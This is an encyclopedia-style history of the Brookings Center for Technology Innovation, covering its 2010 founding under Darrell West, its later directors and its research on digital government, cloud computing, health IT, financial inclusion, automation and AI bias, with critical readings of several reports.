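# The Brookings Center for Technology Innovation: its founding under Darrell West and its history

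## How the Center was founded and where it sits in Brookings

The Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) is a research center at the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. Its scholars write about technology policy, including broadband, electronic health records, and artificial intelligence. Brookings announced the Center on June 25, 2010, with the political scientist Darrell West as founding director. The sociologist Nicol Turner Lee has directed it since July 1, 2020.

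Brookings is much older than the Center. The philanthropist Robert S. Brookings founded its first component, the Institute for Government Research, in 1916, and it merged with two sister organizations in 1927 to form the present institution. Brookings calls itself nonpartisan, though journalists have placed it anywhere from liberal to center-right. It had 615 employees in 2023 and spent $102.3 million in the year to June 2024, according to its tax return for that year, the *2023 Form 990* (2026).

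### Programs, centers and initiatives

The largest research units at Brookings are its five programs. Brookings' *Form 990* for the following year lists their fields as domestic and international economics, foreign policy, sustainable development, governance, and metropolitan policy. Each program is headed by a vice president, whose job is both scholarly and managerial. In the recruitment notice *Vice President and Director of Governance Studies*, Brookings asks for someone who will sit on its executive team, manage the program's scholars and staff, and work with fundraisers to bring in money.

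The Center for Technology Innovation is part of Governance Studies, the Brookings program on American political institutions. Each center works on a narrower subject than the program it belongs to. Brookings lists two other centers in Governance Studies, the Brown Center on Education Policy and the Center for Effective Public Management. The program has more than 60 scholars, some of them non-resident, who work on technology and many other subjects, including the filibuster and school choice.

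Brookings' AI and Emerging Technology Initiative is institution-wide, meaning that it draws people from several programs and belongs to none of them. A Brookings paper on artificial intelligence therefore need not come from the Center. *Diana Burley*, the staff page of Brookings' senior vice president of research, includes such cross-program work among Burley's duties. Brookings has also used the word "initiative" more loosely, calling the Center itself "a new initiative" when it opened.

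### Darrell West before 2010

West had spent 1980–81 at Brookings as a research fellow while finishing a doctorate at Indiana University. After a year of lecturing at the University of Pennsylvania, he joined Brown University and stayed for 26 years. According to his *Curriculum Vita* (West 2017), he became an assistant professor in 1982 and a full professor in 1994, chaired the political science department from 1995 to 2000, and then directed Brown's Taubman Center for Public Policy and American Institutions until 2008.

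For most of that time, West studied elections and the media. His best-known book, *Air Wars*, is about television advertising in campaigns and had reached its seventh edition by 2017. Technology became one of his main subjects in the early 2000s. He published an article on digital government, or e-government (delivering public services through websites and other digital tools), in *Public Administration Review* in 2004 and a book, *Digital Government: Technology and Public Sector Performance*, in 2005. The book won the Don K. Price Award, which the American Political Science Association gives for the best book on technology, and the journal later counted the article among its 75 most influential since 1940, according to Brookings' *Darrell M. West*. From 2006 he also published several papers with Edward Miller on online health information. West had therefore already worked on two of the Center's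 first subjects, digital government and health IT, before he left Brown.

West had also built up a policy center before. Over his eight years as director of the Taubman Center, its annual budget rose from $400,000 to $1.5 million, according to Brookings' announcement of his appointment. In The Brown Daily Herald's *U. looking in-house for West's replacement* (2008), West credited the center with raising $10 million for its endowment and adding more than two dozen courses in those years.

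West was not looking for a job when Brookings approached him, but he told the student newspaper that it had made him "an offer I couldn't refuse" (The Brown Daily Herald, *Darrell West leaving for Brookings*, 2008). The timing also appealed to him because a new administration was about to arrive in Washington. He started on July 1, 2008, as vice president and director of Governance Studies, succeeding Pietro Nivola, who had led the program since 2004.

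Brookings's 2008 announcement of West's appointment focused on politics and government. Strobe Talbott, then president of Brookings, spoke of political polarization, troubled electoral systems, reform of congressional procedure and civil discourse. West spoke of improving American democracy and making political institutions function. Technology appears only in the description of West's books, last in a list after politics, elections and the mass media.

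West's publications then had a rather different focus. His CV lists fourteen policy reports between his arrival and the Center's launch two years later. At least seven are plainly about technology, including digital government, mobile communications, broadband and cloud computing. Only two fall squarely under the themes Talbott had named: a report on advertising in the 2008 nomination contests and one titled "Broken Politics." Titles are a crude measure, and a director's own papers are a small part of a program's work. Still, they suggest that the Center formalized work West was already doing, within a program that had hired him for something else.

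### The launch release

In the launch release, Brookings (2010) set out six areas of study:

- broadband and other digital infrastructure, and how to pay for it;
- innovation in government and the wider public sector;
- cybersecurity, privacy and related questions of law;
- social networks and other digital media;
- health IT, such as electronic records and telemedicine;
- virtual education.

The same release also summarizes West's research interests, and the two lists overlap closely. Both include broadband investment, public sector innovation, health IT and social media. West's interests do not include privacy and cybersecurity or virtual education, although he later wrote about them. Neither list includes artificial intelligence.

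The Center's stated mission was to focus on "delivering research that impacts public debate and policymaking." In practice, that meant identifying and analyzing trends, developing and spreading best practices "to increase innovation," and improving public understanding of why technology innovation matters. This wording mildly favors innovation, and the mission did not include the question of whether more of it would be good. West's own statement left more room for studying harms, because he spoke of technology's legal, economic, social and governance "ramifications" as well as its importance.

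Brookings had made "growth through innovation" one of its top priorities across the institution because it believed innovation was driving economic growth and productivity locally, nationally and globally. Talbott said the Center would be "a leading part of delivering on that priority." This helps to explain why Governance Studies, a program on political institutions, acquired a technology center in 2010, as does the fact that its vice president had written a prize-winning book about technology in government.

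The priority also shaped how the Center would work. Brookings planned to draw on several senior fellows already in Governance Studies and on innovation projects already under way in other programs. It announced no new hires, so on paper the Center began as a grouping of existing staff, led by West. The plan to work across programs had at least one early result, "Building a Long-Term Strategy for Growth through Innovation," which West published in May 2011 with the economist Martin Baily and with Bruce Katz, who led the Metropolitan Policy Program.

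The Center's initial size is much harder to establish. In the release, Brookings gave no budget, thanked no donors and named no member of the Center other than West. No founding budget, staff list or donor list appears to be public. The nearest thing to evidence on staff is the names of West's co-authors. Allan Friedman co-wrote a report on cloud computing privacy with him in October 2010, four months after the launch, and Walter Valdivia joined them on reports about the innovation economy from late 2012. The CV does not give either man's post, so these names only hint at who worked at the Center.

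Later tax returns give only a loose upper limit on the Center's spending. A nonprofit has to itemize spending for its three largest programs, and in the year to June 2024 Brookings reported $21.2 million for Economic Studies, $20.1 million for Global Economy and Development, and $14.8 million for Foreign Policy. Governance Studies must have spent less than $14.8 million, and the Center, as one of its three centers, spent some part of that. These figures don't show what the Center cost in 2010, whereas Brookings published the Taubman Center's budget growth to the dollar.

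### Who has run the Center

A center's director would ordinarily answer to the vice president who heads the program, but Darrell West held both posts for the Center's first ten years. He was already vice president when he became founding director, and he kept both positions until the end of June 2020. During that decade, there was no separate program head between the Center and the president of Brookings, who was Talbott until 2017 and then John R. Allen, a retired general.

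Because West led both Governance Studies and the Center, he did not need another manager's agreement to have the program's senior fellows contribute to the Center or to give it a larger share of the program's attention. But no colleague at the program level had the job of questioning the Center's priorities or comparing its claims on money and staff with those of the other centers. West's role as program head also included helping to raise money for the program whose technology research he directed.

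Other Brookings leaders have also held two posts, as West did. *Leadership*, a Brookings staff list from after his time as vice president, shows that the head of Economic Studies also directs the Retirement Security Project, and the interim head of Governance Studies also directs an initiative on race and prosperity. But when West headed Governance Studies, its Center for Effective Public Management had a separate founding director, Elaine Kamarck, who worked under him.

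In an announcement Brookings published in 2020, West said that Nicol Turner Lee would take over as the Center's director on July 1. He would remain vice president of Governance Studies and a senior fellow in the Center. The Center's founder therefore oversaw Turner Lee as head of the program, while also being one of the scholars in the center she ran.

Turner Lee has a doctorate in sociology from Northwestern University and worked in civil rights and telecommunications policy before joining Brookings as a fellow in 2016. At the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities, which the Federal Communications Commission cited in its National Broadband Plan. She then became vice president and chief research and policy officer of the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council, a nonprofit that promotes equal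 opportunity in the media and communications industries. Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation welcomes Dr. Nicol Turner-Lee* gives this history and describes her task at the Center as research on fairer access to technology.

By the time of her promotion, Turner Lee had also worked on telemedicine, digital education and racial bias in AI, and she was finishing a book on digital access. West praised her for bringing passion to "what often is a dry and technical field." Allen singled out her work on "digital equity and inclusion for historically disadvantaged populations," a concern the 2010 release had not mentioned. The founding agenda had included broadband as a matter of investment, while Turner Lee focused on who had access to it.

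West gave up the vice presidency in 2023 or very close to it. Siviq's *Darrell M West*, a compilation of job titles from Brookings' tax returns, lists him as vice president in the return for the year to June 2023 and as a senior fellow in the next one. FINRA's *Camille M. Busette*, a biography from the securities industry regulator on whose board Busette sat, dates her appointment as interim vice president of Governance Studies to 2023, which is consistent with the tax returns. For the first time since the Center opened, West headed neither the Center nor Governance Studies, the program above it. Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution* lists Busette as full vice president and director as of July 2025.

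Her tenure ended soon afterward. Molly Reynolds became interim head of the program above the Center in August 2025 and permanent head that November (Reynolds, 2026, *CV Molly Reynolds*). Reynolds specializes in Congress and first worked at Brookings as a research coordinator from 2006 to 2009. Her book is about the procedures that let the Senate get around a filibuster. Her field is close to what Talbott described in 2008.

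In late November 2026, Brookings' *Governance Studies* still listed Turner Lee as director. West remained a senior fellow in the Center and co-editor-in-chief of TechTank, its technology policy blog.

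## What the Center studied first: digital government, health IT and mobile technology

West had studied digital government and health IT at Brown, and he continued that work at Brookings. He published a study of cloud computing eleven weeks before the Center's launch. Mobile technology became his most frequent subject only after the Center opened.

### Government websites

By 2008 nearly every American government agency had a website, but what people could do on these sites varied greatly. Some let visitors complete a transaction, while others offered only a form to print, fill in and mail. West and a team at Brown had measured these differences every year since 2000 (Brown University, 2007). The ninth survey was the first to appear at Brookings, although the results were still tabulated at Brown.

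For *State and Federal Electronic Government in the United States, 2008*, West (2008) examined 1,537 websites, about 30 for each state plus 61 federal ones. Each site could earn up to 100 points. It received four points for each of 18 features, such as a privacy policy, foreign language access, credit card payment or the absence of advertising, and one point for each service that a visitor could complete online, up to 28 points. A state's rating was the average score of its sites.

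Delaware ranked first with a score of 83.7. Across the country, 89 percent of sites offered at least one complete online service, up from 22 percent in 2000. But only 3 percent worked on handheld devices. The front pages of 64 percent were written at a 12th-grade level or higher, though about half of Americans read at an eighth-grade level or lower.

The index counted features, so it could not distinguish a good translation or privacy policy from a poor one. None of Delaware's sites passed the automated test for disability access, but because the index weighted features equally, each lost only four points for failing. In a single year, Florida rose from 35th to 3rd in the rankings and Maryland fell from 7th to 48th. A state can gain or lose many points at once by changing one template across all its sites, so these jumps may have little to do with the quality of its services.

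Some of the results are even less reliable. The share of federal sites that passed the disability test fell from 54 to 25 percent, but West switched testing software that year. The state ranking lists Indiana twice and omits Idaho. Brookings labeled the paper a draft that had not been formally reviewed.

West mainly recommended consistency, with a shared layout for the agencies of each state and a privacy policy and search engine on every site. A companion survey, Brookings' *Improving Technology Utilization in Electronic Government around the World, 2008* (2008), covered 1,667 sites in 198 nations and ranked South Korea first. In it, he suggested that smaller and poorer countries build regional sites together to share the cost. West concluded from both surveys that digital government had improved but had not transformed the public sector.

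### The estimate of cloud savings

Cloud computing means running software and storing data on remote servers over the internet instead of on an organization's own machines. In 2010 the federal government was spending nearly $76 billion a year on information technology, and its data centers had grown in number from 493 to 1,200 in a decade. In *Saving Money Through Cloud Computing*, West (2010) tried to estimate how much an agency could save by moving to the cloud.

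Earlier estimates of the savings from moving to the cloud varied widely. Most put them between 39 and 99 percent, but William Forrest, an analyst at the consultancy McKinsey, calculated that moving would cost 144 percent more. West tried to settle the question by looking at what agencies had actually spent. He gathered seven cases from interviews, news coverage and documents, and concluded that agencies "generally saw between 25 and 50 percent savings." He wrote that this would mean billions of dollars in savings for the federal government as a whole.

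| Case | What moved | Saving | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | E-mail, to Google | 23.6% over five years | City projection |
| Washington, D.C. | E-mail, to Google | 48% | Cost per user, from press reports |
| Carlsbad, California | E-mail and web conferencing, to Microsoft | 40% a year | City estimate in a Microsoft case study |
| Miami | Tracking of residents' service requests, to Microsoft | 75% in the first year | City estimate in a Microsoft case study |
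| State Department | Budget application for one fund, from Salesforce | About 75% | Comparison with an estimated in-house cost |
| NASA | Research computing, on its own cloud | No percentage | Interview with a NASA official |
| Air Force 45th Space Wing | 60 servers, replaced by four | $180,000 a year, no percentage | Software supplier's website |

These cases don't support a general figure. Only five include a percentage, and only two of those, Washington and Carlsbad, fall within West's range. The five average about 52 percent, just above the top of the range. The range describes the three city e-mail moves reasonably well, but e-mail is only one of many things a government runs on its computers.

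The higher figures also rest on weaker comparisons. Miami had only a first-year estimate, and the State Department compared its costs with those of a system it never built. Three of the seven cases draw on accounts that suppliers publish to win customers. West included no agency that had lost money by moving or had decided against it, so his sample was a poor test of Forrest's claim that costs would rise.

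Los Angeles shows how a projection can go wrong. The city expected to save about $5.4 million over five years by moving 30,000 employees to Google's email system. Two years after the city signed the contract, its council dropped the plan for 13,000 law enforcement staff because the system could not meet their security requirements, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. won't put LAPD on Google's cloud-based email system*. The other 17,000 employees stayed on the system, and Google said the city had already saved more than $2 million. West had warned that agencies with high security needs would save less, but his estimate still included them.

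Google and Microsoft, the suppliers in four of the seven cases, both publicized the estimate. Google did so on the day of publication, in *Brookings: Cloud computing can save govt agencies 25-50% in costs* (Wingo 2010). Bowermaster publicized it on a Microsoft blog later that month.

West was more cautious in his recommendations than in his headline number. He called for more government spending on cloud computing, clearer purchasing rules, more consistent laws across countries, and a review of privacy and security rules. He also asked the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to collect data on cloud costs and savings, which would have provided evidence that his seven cases could not.

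On July 21, 2010, less than a month after its launch, the Center held a forum on cloud computing in government with officials from three federal agencies. Brookings describes the forum in *Moving to the Cloud*.

### Health IT

Many American doctors and hospitals still used paper records, and those with electronic records often could not exchange them. West's early health work was about patients. In *Digital Medicine* (2009), he and Miller asked why information technology had done so little to change health care, using an analysis of health websites and a November 2005 telephone survey of 1,428 adults.

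West and Miller blamed political divisions, fragmented jurisdiction, unequal access to technology, cost, ethical conflicts and worries about privacy. In a related journal article, *Where's the revolution?* (2009), they reported that few Americans went online for health information, to contact health staff or to buy medical products. Use was lowest among people who had less education, had lower incomes or lived in rural areas. West and Miller therefore recommended better education in using technology, cheap devices and public investment in broadband.

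Edward Shortliffe found the book persuasive but already dated in his review, *Tracking E-health* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). The survey was more than three years old when the book came out, and the field was changing quickly. The book's account of who was being left out has probably aged better than its estimates of how many people used each service.

In January 2011 West shifted his focus from patients to the systems that held their data. Personalized medicine means choosing treatments partly by a patient's genes, which requires genetic, clinical and billing records that a computer can connect. For *Enabling Personalized Medicine through Health Information Technology*, West (2011) interviewed leaders in government, universities, nonprofits and business about the obstacles.

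Technical barriers kept researchers from easily combining records to learn which patients a treatment had helped. The country had 650,000 doctors and 5,800 hospitals, many with incompatible systems, and each hospital had its own terms for symptoms and conditions. Doctors recognized 60 types of leukemia, but the standard diagnostic codes did not reflect that variety.

Payment was another barrier, and the problem was circular. Insurers did not want to pay for a genetic test without proof that it improved care, but researchers found it hard to complete the large trials needed to provide it. Medicare had partly solved this for a test for patients on the blood thinner warfarin by covering the test only within a clinical trial. West wanted insurers to reward good results instead of the number of procedures. He also wanted common codes, more consistent state laws and federal pilot projects.

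His position on privacy was harder to defend. West argued that researchers should be able to reuse de-identified patient records without asking for consent each time. But he reported that as few as 13 genetic features might identify a person, and conceded that anonymity would nearly disappear in personalized medicine. He proposed safeguards, including deleting the most sensitive fields and having "honest brokers" at a hospital control access to tissue samples. These would limit who sees the data but would not make genetic data anonymous, so his argument for reuse without repeated consent is weakest for genetic records, which personalized medicine needs most.

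A year later, in *Health Information Exchanges and Megachange*, West and Friedman (2012) studied the networks meant to solve the sharing problem. A health information exchange lets hospitals, doctors and insurers in an area send one another patient data. Congress had authorized $44 billion for electronic records and related work in 2009, and by 2011 a national survey counted 255 exchanges. Only 24 reported having a sustainable business model, and ten had closed in the past year.

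The paper lists Allan Friedman as the Center's research director, making him the first person besides West known to have held a position there. He and West compared Indiana, Massachusetts, New York, Tennessee and California using interviews and planning documents. They rated conditions in each state using a framework that researchers at the nonprofit MITRE had developed for very large reforms, or "megachange." The framework predicts that such reforms go best where the groups involved agree on goals and are willing to contribute money.

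The stronger exchanges differed from the weaker ones in how they were financed. Indiana's exchange charged hospitals and insurers for useful services such as delivering test results, and it nearly covered its costs, losing $274,329 on a budget of about $8.5 million. A network in Massachusetts broke even on membership fees of $25,000 to $100,000. California's state exchange got nearly all its revenue from federal stimulus money that was about to run out.

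Governance was difficult because the members of an exchange were often competitors, and a hospital had little reason to give its patients' data to a rival. Politics made this worse when Kansas and Oklahoma turned down federal money, partly because they opposed the national health care reform. West and Friedman concluded that exchanges needed a clear vision, agreement on goals, reliable funding and reasons for public and private leaders to cooperate. That advice is rather general, but they acknowledged that five states could not represent the rest. West had been less cautious about generalizing from his seven cloud cases.

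### Mobile technology and access to finance

The exchange paper also cited a survey in which 81 percent of physicians used smartphones in their practices. West soon wrote more about phones than about records. His CV lists ten reports on mobile technology from 2012 to 2014, more than a third of his output in those years. They cover political campaigns, health care, entrepreneurship, invention, poverty, disaster relief and education. The last was "The State of the Mobile Economy" in June 2014.

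The titles suggest that West saw the phone mainly as a tool for other policy goals. Most use optimistic verbs such as "transforming," "driving" and "improving." He surveyed the subject in a 2015 book, *Going Mobile: How Wireless Technology Is Reshaping Our Lives*.

The Center's largest project on access, the Financial and Digital Inclusion Project, began in the summer of 2014. About two billion adults had no bank or mobile money account (mobile money lets people hold and send money by phone), and the project compared what countries were doing about this. *The 2015 Brookings Financial and Digital Inclusion Project Report* (Villasenor, West and Lewis, 2015) scored 21 countries, all of which had committed to widening access to finance. It used 33 indicators, according to Rappler's *PH places 15th in US think tank's financial inclusion report* (2015).

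The four groups of indicators covered a government's commitments, the capacity of its mobile networks, its regulations, and adoption, meaning how many people used financial services. Kenya came first with 89 percent of the possible points, followed by South Africa with 80 and Brazil with 78.

The second edition, *The 2016 Brookings Financial and Digital Inclusion Project Report* (Villasenor, West and Lewis 2016), revised the indicators and added the Dominican Republic, Egypt, El Salvador, Haiti and Vietnam. Kenya ranked first again, with a score of 84 percent. Its score was lower than in the first edition, but because the indicators had changed, this does not show that access to finance there had worsened.

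The scores for 2016 fit a formula in which adoption counts for 40 percent of the total and each of the other three groups for 20 percent. Kenya, for example, scored 89 for commitment, 83 for mobile capacity, 94 for regulation and 78 for adoption:

0.2 × (89 + 83 + 94) + 0.4 × 78 = 84.4

More than half of a country's score therefore came from conditions that might help people use financial services, rather than from actual use. The Philippines scored 76 percent overall but only 42 for adoption, while Chile scored 74 percent overall and 75 for adoption. The adoption score is a better guide than the total to where people actually have access to finance.

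This mix also weakens one of the project's main conclusions, that "country commitments matter." Villasenor and his co-authors observed that most countries with high scores had taken their pledges seriously, but cautioned that correlation need not mean causation. Commitment was part of the score, however, so some of that correlation was built in. In 2016, Colombia, Uganda, the Philippines and Pakistan had full marks for commitment but scored 36 to 58 for adoption, while Kenya, Chile and Turkey scored 89 for commitment and 64 to 78 for adoption. Pledges may still help, since countries where few people have accounts have more reason to make them, but the scorecard cannot show how much.

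In recommendations that depend less on the ranking, Villasenor and colleagues urged governments to set measurable targets, collect better data on women and other underserved groups, adapt their regulations and improve people's financial skills. The 2015 edition had also called for letting companies other than banks offer financial services, and for lowering taxes on smartphones where governments treated them as luxury goods. The third edition, in 2017, again ranked Kenya first, according to CIO Africa.

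### TechTank

The Center also started a blog, TechTank, to comment on new developments without waiting months for a long report. In Brookings' *Announcing TechTank*, West said the blog would highlight new data and encourage discussion of the Center's research. He became editor-in-chief, and Joshua Bleiberg, his co-author on several education reports, became managing editor. Affiliated scholars and invited academics would write the posts.

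TechTank probably began in March 2014. West promised posts on health IT and education standards for the blog's first week, and that month he published reports on mobile health and the Common Core school standards. TechTank was running by August 26, 2015, when it published a post on the first financial inclusion report (Brookings, 2015).

### Counting West's reports

West's 2017 CV lists 49 policy reports after the Center's launch, from October 2010 to December 2016. Sorted by the main subject in their titles, they divide as follows:

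| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
| Mobile technology and the internet | 12 |
| Education | 9 |
| Health | 7 |
| Innovation and economic growth | 6 |
| Cloud computing, security and online trust | 3 |
| News and political campaigns | 3 |
| Financial inclusion | 2 |
| Automation | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

The table has no row for digital government, the field in which West had won his book prize. Four of his fourteen earlier Brookings reports were about technology in government, including the two website surveys and the cloud study. None of the 49 later titles mentions government websites or online public services. Education was a much larger subject than the launch release's single item on virtual education suggested. The innovation group includes the two papers that West wrote with Friedman and Walter Valdivia.

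The totals depend heavily on how one sorts the titles. "How Mobile Devices Are Transforming Health Care" could go under health or mobile technology, and here it counts as health. Moving every health and education report with a wireless technology in its title to the mobile group would raise that group from 12 to 19 and leave only two reports on health, the papers on personalized medicine and information exchanges.

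The list has flaws. One report appears only as "forthcoming," two on the innovation economy have nearly the same title, and the paper that West released at the July 2010 cloud forum is missing. West was running Governance Studies too, so a report such as "Ten Fiscal Leadership Lessons from the Simpson-Bowles Commission" may have had nothing to do with the Center. The CV also leaves out whatever Friedman, Valdivia and Villasenor published without West, and including that work could change the balance of topics considerably.

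## How artificial intelligence came to lead the agenda

Artificial intelligence was on the Center's agenda before 2017 but did not yet lead it. West had written two reports on automation, in 2015 and 2016, but they were a small part of his output. John Allen became president of Brookings in 2017, and in April 2018 he and West published a long paper that set out a full policy program for AI.

### Robots, jobs and benefits

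West's assistant, Hillary Schaub, was once trying to reschedule a meeting with someone whose assistant, Amy, kept emailing her over a weekend. Schaub eventually realized that Amy was software. She and West wrote a TechTank post about Amy in April 2015, and West retold the story that October at the start of *What happens if robots take the jobs?*

The paper is more about benefits than robots. West argued that the United States had delivered health insurance and pensions largely through full-time jobs since the Second World War. If companies came to need far fewer workers, many people would lose their benefits as well as their wages.

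West's evidence on whether that would happen was mixed. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47 percent of American workers held jobs with a high probability of being automated within 20 years. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the economy to add 15.6 million jobs between 2012 and 2022, and the economists David Autor and Richard Freeman doubted that technology explained the recent weakness in hiring. West thought the bureau had underestimated the disruption because it made few assumptions about new technology. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show how many jobs technology would eliminate.

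West began by asking what would happen if society needed fewer workers. He ended by stating that "we will not need all the workers that we have," though he had not established this.

West's proposals included a basic income, perhaps tied to volunteer work, and a broader earned income tax credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid workers. He also suggested "activity accounts," funded by workers, employers and the government, to pay for retraining. Some of his ideas would not reach the people he was most worried about. He acknowledged that profit-sharing does nothing for people without jobs, and Congress would have to redesign the tax credit before it could help them. A basic income and benefits separate from employment fit his argument better.

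West discussed the question at a public forum on October 26, 2015. The Brookings transcript, *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015), lists his panelists as Nick Hanauer, co-founder of the firm Second Avenue Partners, and Scott Santens, a writer who advocated a basic income. Neither of the skeptical economists from the paper was on the panel.

### Driverless cars in five places

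AI was more central to West's next report on automation, *Moving forward* (2016), which compared policy on self-driving vehicles in China, Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States. He argued that the key to the technology was software, not the physical car, because the vehicle had to combine data from cameras, sensors and detailed maps fast enough to avoid a collision. West expected driverless cars to reach the market by 2021 and to spread first among taxis, delivery trucks and transport for older and disabled people.

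He found a different obstacle in almost every place:

| Place | Main obstacle | West's advice |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nearly ten ministries and departments with some authority, and a ban on road tests | Create a national framework, allow tests and invest in highways |
| Europe | Carmakers with too little expertise in AI | Build up AI skills and avoid overly strict rules on location data |
| Japan and Korea | Cautious governments and manufacturers | Decide whether the technology is a priority and, if so, invest in AI and mapping |
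| United States | Conflicting rules in 50 states | Adopt uniform guidelines and fund the $4 billion test program that President Obama had proposed |

Safety was a large part of West's case for autonomous cars. About 94 percent of American road accidents involve human error, and a Virginia Tech study found that drivers of partly automated cars took an average of 17 seconds to respond when prompted to take over. West therefore thought fully autonomous cars might be safer than partly autonomous ones.

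Some of his numbers are weaker than they look. He cited an insurance institute's estimate that automated safety features would cut American road deaths by 31 percent, but these were features such as collision warnings and blind spot detection, which cars with human drivers can have too. West also used figures from engineers at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, to say that a human driver at 120 kilometers per hour needs 40 meters to stop and an on-board computer only 6.7. Those are the distances a car covers during reaction times of 1.2 and 0.2 seconds, before it begins to slow down:

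33.3 meters per second × 1.2 seconds = 40 meters

33.3 meters per second × 0.2 seconds = 6.7 meters

Braking then adds the same distance in both cases. The computer keeps its advantage of about 33 meters, but no ordinary car can stop from that speed in 6.7 meters.

West's sources included interviews with people at Baidu, Google and Intel, all of which had a commercial interest in self-driving vehicles. He raised ethical problems, such as how a car should choose between hitting one child and hitting ten, but did not resolve them. Most of his advice was about making the vehicles easier to deploy. He called California's rules "overly restrictive" because they required a driver and manual controls, and he wanted criminal penalties for people who interfered with the vehicles.

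### The work with John Allen

In 2018, West published a major paper on AI and a book, *The Future of Work: Robots, AI, and Automation*, which returned to the subject of his 2015 paper. In a related essay, *Will robots and AI take your job?*, he reused the 2015 paper's example of Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, whose hero wakes up in 2000 to find that people stop working at 45 and everyone has full benefits.

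He wrote the paper, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018), with Allen. They wanted to explain AI to policymakers and other readers, because in a 2017 survey of 1,500 senior American business leaders only 17 percent had said they were familiar with it. West and Allen described its uses in finance, national security, health care, criminal justice, transportation and city government, and then made nine recommendations:

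- give researchers more access to data while protecting privacy;
- spend more public money on unclassified AI research;
- teach students and workers the skills they will need;
- create a federal advisory committee on AI;
- work with state and local officials;
- regulate broad principles and not specific algorithms;
- take complaints about bias seriously;
- keep humans able to oversee and control AI systems;
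- penalize malicious uses and improve cybersecurity.

Parts of the paper predate Allen's presidency. The definition of AI and the passage on automated stock trading are nearly the same as in West's 2015 paper, and much of the explanation of how driverless cars navigate comes from the 2016 report. The section on national security was new. It describes "hyperwar," in which AI speeds up military decisions so much that commanders have little time to intervene. That material most likely came from Allen, given his military career.

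West and Allen did not want governments to "crack open the 'black boxes'" and examine how particular algorithms work. They thought this would slow innovation, and they criticized the European Union's new data protection law for putting European companies at a disadvantage. But they wanted more transparency about how AI systems operate, and they wanted laws against discrimination to cover digital platforms.

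These positions are partly compatible. A regulator can detect some discrimination by comparing how a system treats different groups, without reading any code. But someone who has lost a loan or a job because of an algorithm needs to know about that particular decision, and the European law that West and Allen criticized gave people a right to challenge it. Their main statistic on bias comes from a Harvard study of decisions made by Airbnb hosts, not algorithms, so it doesn't settle the matter. The study found that hosts were about 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctly African American names.

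A bill in Congress would have given a new advisory committee 540 days to report, and West and Allen proposed cutting that to 180 because the field was moving so fast. At *The Dawn of a New Era*, a Brookings forum in June 2018, Allen moderated the panel on security and West moderated the one on transportation, health care and resource management.

The two men expanded their argument in a 2020 book, *Turning Point*, with case studies of health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and defense. The book also covers the "techlash," the public backlash against technology companies, according to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. At the launch event, *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), West said that public policy would be the crucial factor in whether AI turned out well.

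Their recommendations in *Turning Point* put more weight on restraint. The publisher's summary, as reproduced by the Norwegian bookseller Ark, includes stronger government oversight and clearer rules on when companies are responsible for harm, neither of which was among the nine headline recommendations of 2018.

### Bias and access

Turner Lee led a second line of work on AI, which focused on the people it treats unfairly. In May 2019 she published "Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation" with Paul Resnick, a professor at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton, a specialist in consumer privacy. They traced bias mainly to data that reflect past discrimination or represent some groups poorly.

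Turner Lee and her co-authors wanted companies to write a "bias impact statement," a set of questions to work through before and after releasing a system. They also asked lawmakers to update civil rights laws for digital services and to give companies some legal protection when they use sensitive data, such as race, to test for bias. The paper described how a company might act on West and Allen's earlier call to take bias seriously.

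At the *Turning Point* event in August 2020, just after becoming the Center's director, Turner Lee said she ran an "AI Bias Initiative" at Brookings, so she had a project on AI bias well before the AI Equity Lab.

Brookings dates the AI Equity Lab to 2023 in *Why an equity lens is critical in the design and deployment* and on the staff page *Nicol Turner Lee*. WorkRise's event notice *AI in Employment and Hiring* (2023) describes the Lab as a new project that Turner Lee would present on October 18, alongside a conversation with the chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. She gave another presentation, *The AI Equity Lab* (2023), on December 4. Brookings' essay *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech*, dated February 29, 2024, has a heading about the Lab's "launch," but the project was at least four months old by then.

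The essay's main example is Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman whom Detroit police arrested in February 2023 after facial recognition software matched an old photograph of her to a robbery suspect. Unlike the suspect, Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Her arrest was the third known false arrest of this kind in Detroit.

The Lab responds to such cases by bringing different people into the design of AI. Brookings says it holds workshops on areas such as criminal justice, housing and health care, provides a platform for research, and keeps a directory of underrepresented experts called the "Hidden Figures Repository." Turner Lee has run the Lab with Renee Cummings, a data science professor at the University of Virginia. Brookings counts more than 60 experts who have taken part, but that figure does not show whether any AI system or law changed as a result.

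Better design can help when the fault lies in the data, for instance when a system was trained on too few dark-skinned faces. It would have helped Woodruff less if the police were ready to arrest someone based on a poor match. As the essay also points out, police often use facial recognition without guidelines or training. For cases like hers, rules on police use probably matter more than who helps design the system.

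Turner Lee's work on AI grew out of her work on broadband, including her national study of its adoption among minorities. Her book *Digitally Invisible*, about Americans without adequate internet access, appeared in 2024. *Nicol Turner Lee, Ph.D*, a September 2025 biography on Congress's website, lists broadband and the digital divide before AI. In the 2024 essay, she argues that people need to be online to benefit from AI.

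Both subjects concern who loses out from new technology, though the harm can have opposite causes. Wider access solves the problem for families that a broadband network doesn't reach, but it does little about the harm from predictive policing software. According to the essay, Black and Hispanic people suffer partly because police databases include too many of them, so the software flags them more often.

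### The Brookings-wide initiative

Brookings established its AI and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2018, according to its news release naming Elham Tabassi as the initiative's new director (Brookings, 2025). The release doesn't list the initiative's first leader. Chris Meserole was an earlier director, and Lawfare's *Chris Meserole* also describes him as a fellow in Foreign Policy. He left in 2023 to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

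Tabassi started on March 10, 2025. She came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, where she was the lead author of a widely used framework for managing AI risks. Her research post is in Global Economy and Development, and neither she nor Meserole came from Governance Studies.

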